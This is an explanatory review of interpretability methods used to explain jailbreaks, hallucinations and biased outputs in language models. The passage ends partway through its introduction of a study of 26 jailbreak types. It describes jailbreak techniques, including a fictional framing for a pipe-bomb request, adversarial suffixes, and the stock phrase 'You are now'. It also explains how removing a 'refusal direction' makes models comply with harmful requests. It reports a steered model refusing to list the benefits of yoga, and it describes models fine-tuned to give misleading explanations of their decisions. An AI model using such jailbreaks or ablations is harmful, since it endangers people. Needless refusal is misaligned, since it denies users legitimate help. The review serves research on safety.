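# Explaining jailbreaks, hallucinations and biased outputs from a language model's internal states

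## Language model internals and the tools that read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. As it does this, it produces long lists of numbers called activations (or hidden states), which users ordinarily never see. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these activations, and of the learned weights that generate them, to explain what a model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models this way makes them safer in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The question is hard to answer in general but somewhat easier for particular failures, such as when a model answers harmful requests, invents facts, or makes decisions that change with a person's race or gender.

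### Jailbreaks, hallucinations and biased outputs

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to build a pipe bomb, but comply when the user asks for a scene from a novel in which an engineer teaches his nephew to build one, step by step. Besides this kind of role-play, Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, also list requests disguised by an encoding or a little-used language, strings of characters that an algorithm has optimised to produce compliance, and attacks that spread a request over several turns.

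Hallucination covers two kinds of error. In the first, the model invents a fact. For example, a model asked for the birthplace of an obscure nineteenth-century botanist may confidently name a town that has no connection with him. The prompt could not have supplied the answer, so the error comes from what the model retained from training, and from its answering at all when it retained nothing. In the second, the model contradicts information in its prompt. For example, it may summarize a tenancy agreement with a 30-day notice period and give the period as 60 days. A method that catches the first kind of error may well miss the second.

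A biased output is one that changes with a person's race, gender or similar attribute when that attribute should make no difference. Advice on prostate screening should depend on sex, but a model shows bias if it tends to recommend interviews for applicants with men's names over otherwise identical applicants with women's names. A single pair of applications, such as one from Daniel and one from Danielle, is weak evidence because a trivial rewording can also change a close decision. The evidence comes from a consistent shift over many pairs. Unlike the other failures, bias can't be identified from a single output, because each rejection can look reasonable on its own.

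### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before the model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" might become nine tokens. The software also places the tokens in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Kumar and Ahuja divide the resulting sequence into system tokens, which precede the request; instruction tokens, which make up the request; and post-instruction tokens, the fixed markers that follow the request and mark the start of the model's turn.

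Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model that turns up in many of these experiments. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. No layer overwrites the vector at a position. It computes something and adds the result, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does the following:

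h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the stream that enters the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention output is added. Over all layers, the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and every component's output, so a researcher can isolate one component's contribution and subtract it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies in a weighted mix of their information. At "lock", a head might copy in information from "neighbour's", so that the vector represents somebody else's lock. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately and, as Barez and colleagues note, often retrieves stored facts.

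Activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. System tokens come before the user's request, so for a given system prompt their activations are the same whatever the user asks. Post-instruction tokens follow the request, so their activations vary with it even though their text is always the same. At the last of these tokens, the residual stream holds the information the model uses to begin its reply, so researchers often look at post-instruction positions for the difference between a refusal and an answer.

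After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For the lock question, "I" might get 0.7 (the start of "I can't help with that") and "First" 0.1. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again for the next one. Generating full answers is slow, so Kumar and Ahuja measure how their interventions change the first token's probabilities, a proxy that works well in their experience.

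### Tools that read activations

Most of the tools rely on the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If so, the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis holds in some settings and fails in others. Barez and colleagues warn that even where it holds, the direction a researcher finds may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept.

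A probe is the simplest application. The researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand texts through the model, each labelled for some property, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher stores each text's activation at a chosen layer and position, then trains a small classifier on these activations to predict the labels. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. The trained probe gives each new text a score. High accuracy on texts outside the training set shows that the property is decodable, meaning that the activation contains enough information to recover it. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand and have labels for it.

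Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They answer a difficulty that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) set out to solve: single neurons tend to respond in several unrelated contexts, possibly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE takes in an activation h and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder produces the weights z, its decoder rebuilds the activation, and training minimises

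‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to zero. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives dictionary sizes of 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. Features are unnamed at first, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate each one most and writes a label, such as "legal disclaimers", which can be wrong or too broad. Some features never fire, some duplicate each other, and training again from a different random start can yield a different set. An SAE can therefore suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, but its list may be incomplete and the model may not divide things up in the same way.

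Other tools turn activations into words. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring matrix to an intermediate layer's activations and returns the tokens that would be most likely if the computation stopped there. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a copy of a model into an "oracle" that answers questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one activation from the model under study at each placeholder, rescaled to the length of the vector already there, and the oracle replies in ordinary language. Its roughly one million training examples include questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, yes-or-no classification questions, and tasks that require predicting the text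 just before or just after the activations it received.

An oracle that can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation can then answer the question from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this "text inversion" among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this need in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable.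 To keep them readable, the researchers start both copies on text summaries and penalize drifting too far, but some descriptions still contain false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Such claims are easy to check against the text, but claims about a model's internal reasoning are not, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and then seek confirmation by other means.

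### Tools that intervene

The methods described so far are correlational, in that a researcher observes an activation and learns what accompanies it. To find out what an activation does, the researcher has to change it and watch the output, and the same directions and features can be used to make the change. Bhalla and colleagues treat probes, SAEs and the logit lens as reversible translations. They turn the activation into readable quantities, edit one of them, turn the result back into an activation, and let the model continue. Natural-language autoencoders can be used in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrite a description so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", pass both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two results to the model's residual stream.

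Adding a direction in this way is called steering. A common recipe takes the average activation over texts with some property, subtracts the average over texts without it, and calls the difference v. During generation the software replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To remove a direction instead, it subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Steering has no effect when the steering strength α is too small and produces gibberish when it is too large, so Bhalla and colleagues score an intervention on whether the intended change appears and whether the text stays grammatical, consistent and relevant. If steering along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, that direction has a causal influence on it. This is not enough to explain the behaviour, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that plays no part when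 the model runs normally.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation recorded from another. A researcher runs the plain lock question, which the model refuses, and stores the activations. She then runs a jailbreak version, which the model answers, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If the model then refuses, the stored activation carries something that refusal depends on. The size of the effect is M(unpatched run) − M(patched run), where M is a number that summarises the output, such as the logit of "I" minus the logit of "First". Patching is easiest when the prompts match token for token, or nearly so, as the applications from Daniel and Danielle do, but a jailbreak may be many times longer than the request inside it. Kumar and Ahuja deal with this by repeating the activations of the shorter request until the lengths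 match. They patch one SAE feature at a time so that each change has a label.

Testing every patch quickly becomes impractical. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 1,600 residual-stream activations, and with 16,000 features at each layer, there are about 25 million candidate patches. Gradient attribution estimates the effects of all of them at once. One backward pass through the network gives the rate at which M changes with each activation, and multiplying this rate by the change a patch would make gives the patch's approximate effect. The estimate would be exact only if M changed linearly with the activations, which it does not. Researchers can therefore use gradient scores to shortlist patches, then run those patches to measure their actual effects.

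Attribution graphs apply a similar calculation to a whole chain of features. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, researchers first build a replacement model in which sparse, labelled features stand in for the MLPs. They run one prompt through it, hold the attention patterns fixed, and compute how much each active feature directly raises or lowers each later one. They then prune the result to a diagram for that prompt, which leads from the input tokens through intermediate features to the output token. Because the replacement model only approximates the original, this route is a hypothesis until interventions on the original model support it.

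### Why a decodable property may go unused

Suppose a probe recovers an applicant's gender from a model's activations with near-perfect accuracy. This is expected, since the applicant's name is in the prompt and the model has to get the pronouns right, but it doesn't show whether gender affected the recommendation. The central limitation of probing, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that a probe finds a correlation between activations and a property without establishing that the property is involved in the model's predictions. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany the property. A probe with enough capacity can also compute the property from information that the model never combined.

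Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's own True or False answer is to each feature. Only about 12% of the top features appeared near the top of both rankings. Deleting 23 features from this shared group flipped 10.5% of the answers on average, compared with 5.9% for 23 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for 23 random ones. The probe-only features therefore had more than half the effect of the shared ones, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most, at least for this one probe in one model.

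*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that an activation is irrelevant. If a researcher removes a direction and the behaviour persists, that doesn't quite prove the direction is irrelevant either, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

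### Levels of access

The methods an investigator can use depend on her access to the model. If she has access only to its text, like most people who use a commercial chatbot, she can reword the prompt, change a name in it from Daniel to Danielle, ask the same question twenty times and compare the answers, or read any reasoning the model writes out. These are called black-box methods.

Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which can reveal uncertainty or differences that the text does not show. A model may flatly state "1887" while assigning that year a probability of 31% and 1889 a probability of 29%. It may also answer "Yes" for two applicants, with a probability of 90% for one and 65% for the other. Methods that use these probabilities require more than the text but not the model's activations, so it is useful to note which studies rely on them.

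The tools described above are white-box methods, which require access to some or all of a model's activations, gradients and weights. Developers have full access to their own models, and anyone can have it for models whose weights are public. Most outside research therefore uses the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, though Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, could also use the closed model Claude Haiku 3.5. Anyone who has a model's weights can also prompt it and sample from it, so a white-box result should be compared with what the same person could have learned from its text outputs.

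## What an interpretability result has to beat

Suppose a probe trained on a chat model's activations picks out jailbreak prompts with 95% accuracy. If a classifier that only counts the words in each prompt reaches 94%, the activations add very little. The word counter is a baseline, a simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. Which baseline is fair depends on the claim, and researchers make at least four kinds of claims about model internals.

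| Claim | Example | What the result has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| "We can detect the failure" | A probe flags invented birthplaces | A classifier that sees only the text; asking the model whether its answer is right; asking the original question repeatedly and comparing the answers |
| "We can change it" | Steering restores a refusal | An instruction in the prompt; fine-tuning |
| "We know why it happened" | A "fiction" feature weakened the refusal | Editing the prompt and resampling; reading the transcript, including any reasoning the model wrote out |
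| "We found something unknown" | An SAE feature exposes a bias nobody suspected | Automated prompting with an equal budget |

Detection needs a text-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the same texts without the activations. A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe can use any cue in the wording. If most jailbreaks in a dataset begin with "You are now" and the harmless prompts don't, a probe can score well by detecting that phrase. The baseline shows how accurate a classifier can be using only such cues. Hallucination benchmarks need a similar check, since text similarity alone may separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

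Prompting can also support causal claims. Suppose an investigator thinks the model answered the pipe-bomb request because of its fictional setting. She can remove the novel from the prompt but keep the nephew, then do the reverse, and sample fifty replies to each version. If compliance drops sharply only when the novel is removed, she has causal evidence about the prompt without examining the model's internal states. An internal explanation has to add to this, for example by predicting which untried rewordings will also work.

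The claim that a tool led to a discovery is the hardest to test fairly, because discovery depends on effort as well as tools. If a team finds a hidden behaviour after a week of studying SAE features, it has shown that a week with an SAE was enough. To show that the SAE mattered, the team would have to give an automated prompting system the same time, queries and computing power, and see whether that system missed the behaviour.

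### Controls for the tool itself

A tool can also produce impressive results when there is nothing to find. In steering experiments, any large enough vector changes the output somehow, so researchers compare the steering vector with a random one of the same length. Tiwari and colleagues deleted random features for the same purpose.

The simplest check on a probe is to retrain it on shuffled labels. Accuracy on new texts should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something has leaked from the training set into the test set. A stricter check is a control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so that "lock" might always be 1 and "neighbour" always 0. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real property, its score probably reflects its own capacity more than anything the model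 represents.

Another control replaces the trained model with an untrained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to predict which tokens activate the feature. In many settings, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few. An SAE can therefore find an accurately labelled feature for a word such as "lock" even in an untrained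 network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version kept the dictionary entries at their random starting values while the encoder learned, and another kept the encoder random while the dictionary learned. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the dictionary entries move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or above. On the main results, the restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying texts with individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French.

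The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, though, which is random only in a loose sense. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction it learned during training. The fully frozen versions usually did worse. On fact editing, a frozen dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62 and a frozen encoder 0.63, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of the metrics rather than a final judgment on SAEs.

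Their experiment with artificial activations is harder to dismiss. They built the activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, capturing about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE may therefore miss the feature behind an unusual failure, since that feature may well be rare.

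### SAE features against plain probes

An SAE might still be useful for detection if its features make better inputs to a classifier than raw activations do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. It compared probes trained on Gemma-2-9B's raw activations at the last token with probes trained on a small set of SAE features, typically the 16 or 128 whose average activations differed most between the two classes. It also tested conditions in which readable features ought to help: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts.

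Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If they had compared many SAE probes on one test set, some SAE probe would have won by luck, so they chose a method for each task before testing it, as a practitioner has to. They selected the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

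With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. It also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. Validation data would be misleading when labels were wrong or texts were unfamiliar, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a plain one. The SAE probe was no better overall. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the idea.

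The same study shows how easily a weak baseline can make a method look successful. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token but the plain probes could not, the figure rose to 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the plain probes a learned way of combining tokens, and the figure dropped to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from letting only the SAE probes use the whole text. They regard the study as one data point and accept that further work on SAE probes might reverse the result, provided the baselines receive equal effort.

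### Steering against prompting

Claims about changing a model face a stronger rival, because users can often get what they want by asking for it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the options on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

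3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "bridge" over and over. The researchers chose each steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. They also tested how well the methods detect concepts in text.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
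|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, which is further evidence that researchers can't always control a property they can decode. A detector based on word counts scored within three points of the best one. A language model had written the positive examples on request, so their vocabulary probably revealed many of the concepts, which makes the other detectors' high scores weaker evidence about activations.

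Prompting has an advantage in AxBench's steering test because developers trained these models to follow instructions. It is still the right baseline for someone who only wants to produce the behaviour. Comparing a feature with prompting is less useful for judging whether the feature corresponds to something the model uses, since a feature could have a real but small effect and still steer the model less well than an instruction. AxBench also doesn't include an adversary trying to undo the instruction, so its ranking may not apply to jailbreaks.

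Wu and colleagues suspected that bad labels partly explained the SAEs' poor performance, and later work supports them. Researchers usually choose a feature by its label, which describes the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that those texts are a poor guide to how well a feature steers, and that choosing features by their influence on the output closes most of the gap.

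In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced AxBench's automatic labels with tags that people had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and matched each tag to features active on posts with that tag. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, their SAE scores came close to the LoRA score in AxBench. Prompting also improved and stayed ahead, perhaps because the tags were simpler to follow than AxBench's labels.

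The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts from AxBench and kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. They therefore tested concepts for which the SAE already had a good feature, and a user with a particular concept in mind may not find one. Their results also seem to conflict with those of *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Their procedure included a filter for influence on the output, but removing it reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that input activations can identify good steering features after all. The problem may have been the automatic labels rather than the activations used to produce them. The question remains open, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) still finds that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

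### Explanations and the elicitation confounder

An explanation of a failure should help someone predict the model's behaviour in new cases. Counterfactual simulatability tests this by giving a reader an explanation of one output and asking her to predict what the model will do with altered versions of the input. Suppose a model rejects Danielle's application, and the explanation is a two-year gap in her employment. The reader should predict that closing the gap will change the decision and that changing the name to Daniel will not. If the reader's predictions are no better than those of someone without the explanation, the explanation fails the test, however plausible it sounds.

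The investigator may not have needed a white-box tool to find the explanation, because the model might have mentioned the employment gap if asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "elicitation confounder" for cases where a white-box tool appears to help but prompting alone would have produced the same gain. This is hard to rule out when the investigator working without the tool never tried asking the model.

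Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be a transcript of the model's answers to some queries, V any explanation the investigator has elicited, and W the tool's output. She has to predict the model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given certain information, then

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information about Y that W adds once D, V and X are known. The unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The proof considers the investigator's estimate of the probability of a "yes". New information can raise her accuracy by no more than the average distance it moves this estimate, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance.

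Suppose the transcript and explanation leave "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the tool moves the probability of "yes" to either 55% or 45%. The tool then adds about 0.005 nats of information, so the bound is √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The investigator's accuracy rises by exactly that much, from 50% to 55%. In other cases the gain is smaller than the bound. If "yes" was already 90% likely and the tool moves the estimate to 85% or 95%, she guesses "yes" either way and gains nothing. Once the tool adds 0.5 nats, the bound allows a gain of 50 points, the largest possible improvement on a coin toss, so the bound is informative only when the tool adds little information.

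The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. A real investigator may gain more from a tool than the bound, because the tool can show her something she could have worked out from the transcript but didn't.

### The Pando experiment

To measure the gain in practice, Zhong and colleagues needed to control how readily a model explains its decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model recommends for or against buying a car described by ten fields, including brand, drivetrain, miles per gallon and price. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields, for example "yes if the car has all-wheel drive and costs less than $40,000". The other scenarios involve choosing films and judging policy violations.

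A third of the models learned to follow each decision with a faithful explanation of the rule. Another third learned to give a false explanation that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest learned to answer without explaining. GPT-5.1, acting as the investigator, saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that guess to 90 new inputs. One black-box method also gave the investigator explanations, obtained by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

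The table gives the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side.

| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
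| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models to explain themselves was the best method when their explanations were faithful, but it was worse than using the examples alone when the explanations were misleading. Relevance patching, which modifies the backward pass used to compute gradients, beat the examples alone by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and plain gradients beat them by 2.6 to 2.9. SAEs, the logit lens and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching's lead grew to about 10 points where explanations were absent or misleading.

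Accuracy understates what the gradients revealed, because an investigator can identify the right fields without knowing the price at which "yes" becomes "no". Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored the fields named in each inferred rule using F1, which penalises both wrong and missing fields. For models with no explanation training, relevance patching scored 78.4% and the examples alone scored 61.6%.

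To find out why the tools differed, the researchers compared the importance scores each tool gave the same field in different models. The drivetrain, for example, should get a high score in a model that uses it and a low one in a model that ignores it. In 80 car-purchase models, whether a field was part of the model's rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19% for plain gradients, after allowing for the field's identity and value. For the logit lens the figure was about 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%, so its scores depended heavily on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

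Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model reaches its decision, whereas the other tools mostly track how it represents the task. This is plausible because a gradient measures how the score for "yes" over "no" responds to a field's tokens, while an SAE feature for BMWs can be active because the text mentions a BMW, even if brand has no effect on the decision. Ranking SAE features by gradient might have fixed this, but the resulting scores contained almost no information about the rule. The researchers suspect that SAE features decompose the gradient poorly. A less damning possibility is that the SAEs lack features for the planted rules, since they came from GemmaScope, a public collection, and nobody retrained them on the 720 models.

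A program included in Pando also qualifies the positive result. It generates many decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without access to the models' internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, and the last score is practically level with relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that were decision trees, information GPT-5.1 did not have. Even so, better reasoning about the transcript might have recovered part of what the gradients contributed. Pando also suits gradients because its fields correspond neatly to words in the prompt, whereas a jailbreak or a bias may have no such tidy set of candidate causes.

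### What access to the model is for

Pando tests prediction with a fixed set of examples, but much of the appeal of looking inside a model is that it might lead investigators to something they hadn't thought to test. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to check the dataset, where the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. When they later ran a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation, so the SAE had not been necessary.

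Another SAE feature revealed ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct, and a plain probe found such sentences too. The SAE had two modest advantages. On the examples where a panel of language models disagreed with the dataset's labels, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the probe. SAE features also come with ready-made labels, which makes this kind of browsing quick.

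Casper and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for access to models' internals in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send queries may never find the prompts that trigger a failure, and if she does, she has little evidence for diagnosing it. With the weights, she can use gradients to search for attacks, study activations, and fine-tune the model to see whether it retains a dangerous capability despite its refusals. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting as a behavioural science suited to systems that people train rather than program. They point out that prompting first revealed abilities such as step-by-step reasoning.

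These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues are arguing about access, and an auditor with access to the weights can still prompt the model. Poor results for SAEs don't refute their argument, because gradients and fine-tuning also require access, and gradients are what helped in Pando. Holtzman and Tan's argument counts against a different assumption, that an explanation in terms of activations is automatically deeper than one from a well-designed set of prompts. An auditor with full access and a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on prompting and how much on studying the model's internals. Benchmarks such as AuditBench, in which investigators examine models with hidden behaviours, are more relevant to that decision than Pando is.

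## The refusal direction and how jailbreak prompts suppress it

Chat models refuse very different requests in much the same words, so they may also compute those refusals in much the same way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested this idea in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that controlled whether the model refused. Later researchers have tried to explain jailbreaks by the effect of jailbreak prompts on this direction.

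### Deriving the direction

The refusal direction follows the usual recipe for a steering vector, with harmful requests on one side and harmless ones on the other. At one layer and one post-instruction token, it is

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂. The projection h·r̂ measures how far an activation h extends along the direction, and the formula for removing a direction becomes

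h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the activations (6, 2) and (2, 4), and two harmless requests produce (3, −2) and (−1, 0). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), and their difference is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If the lock-picking question produces (5, 5), its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Removing the direction leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero. Adding r to the harmless activation (3, −2) gives (6, 2), the activation produced by the first harmful request.

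Now suppose a jailbreak version of the lock question produces (6, −2). Its projection is only 2, and researchers look for this kind of drop. They usually report it as cosine similarity, the projection divided by the length of h, which here falls from 0.99 to 0.32. But cosine similarity can also fall when the projection doesn't, because the vector has grown in another direction. The activation (13, −1) has a projection of 7, the same as the plain question's, but a cosine similarity of 0.54. A long jailbreak may add a lot of unrelated content to an activation, so a lower cosine similarity doesn't prove that the harmful part has shrunk. The added length may still affect the model, since the rescaling step before each attention module and MLP shrinks long vectors, including the harmful part.

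A difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets of requests. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the two sets probably differ in topic and phrasing as well as harm. The researchers computed a candidate direction for every layer and post-instruction position, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation requests while changing little else. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the direction does and leaves open what it represents.

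### Two causal tests

In the first test, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction while each model answered 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe answers. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because this method would count gibberish as compliance, they also used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, to check whether the answers were unsafe.

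In the second test, the models began to refuse harmless requests too when researchers added the direction as the models processed 100 of them. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The removal test is better evidence than the addition test about how the models normally work. It stopped refusals the models would otherwise have produced, so those refusals depended on something along the direction. The addition test shows only that the direction can cause a refusal, which an instruction in the prompt could also do. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that their findings may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

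### One adversarial suffix

Arditi and colleagues also studied an actual jailbreak, in which an optimised string called an adversarial suffix is placed after a harmful request. They ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The cosine similarity between the model's activations at the last token and the refusal direction was high for the requests alone and with a random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. Extra length alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall.

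To find the source of the change, Arditi and colleagues projected each attention head's output onto r̂, which gives the head's direct contribution to the refusal direction, and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix, much of their attention moved to the suffix, and their contributions dropped. The harmful words were still in the prompt, but these heads copied less information from them to the position where the reply begins.

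### From one suffix to 26 types of jailbreak

Evidence from one suffix in one small model isn't enough to support a general explanation. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on seven models. Most of their analysis uses four models that were easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). They used three Llama models, which resisted most of the jailbreaks, for a smaller check.

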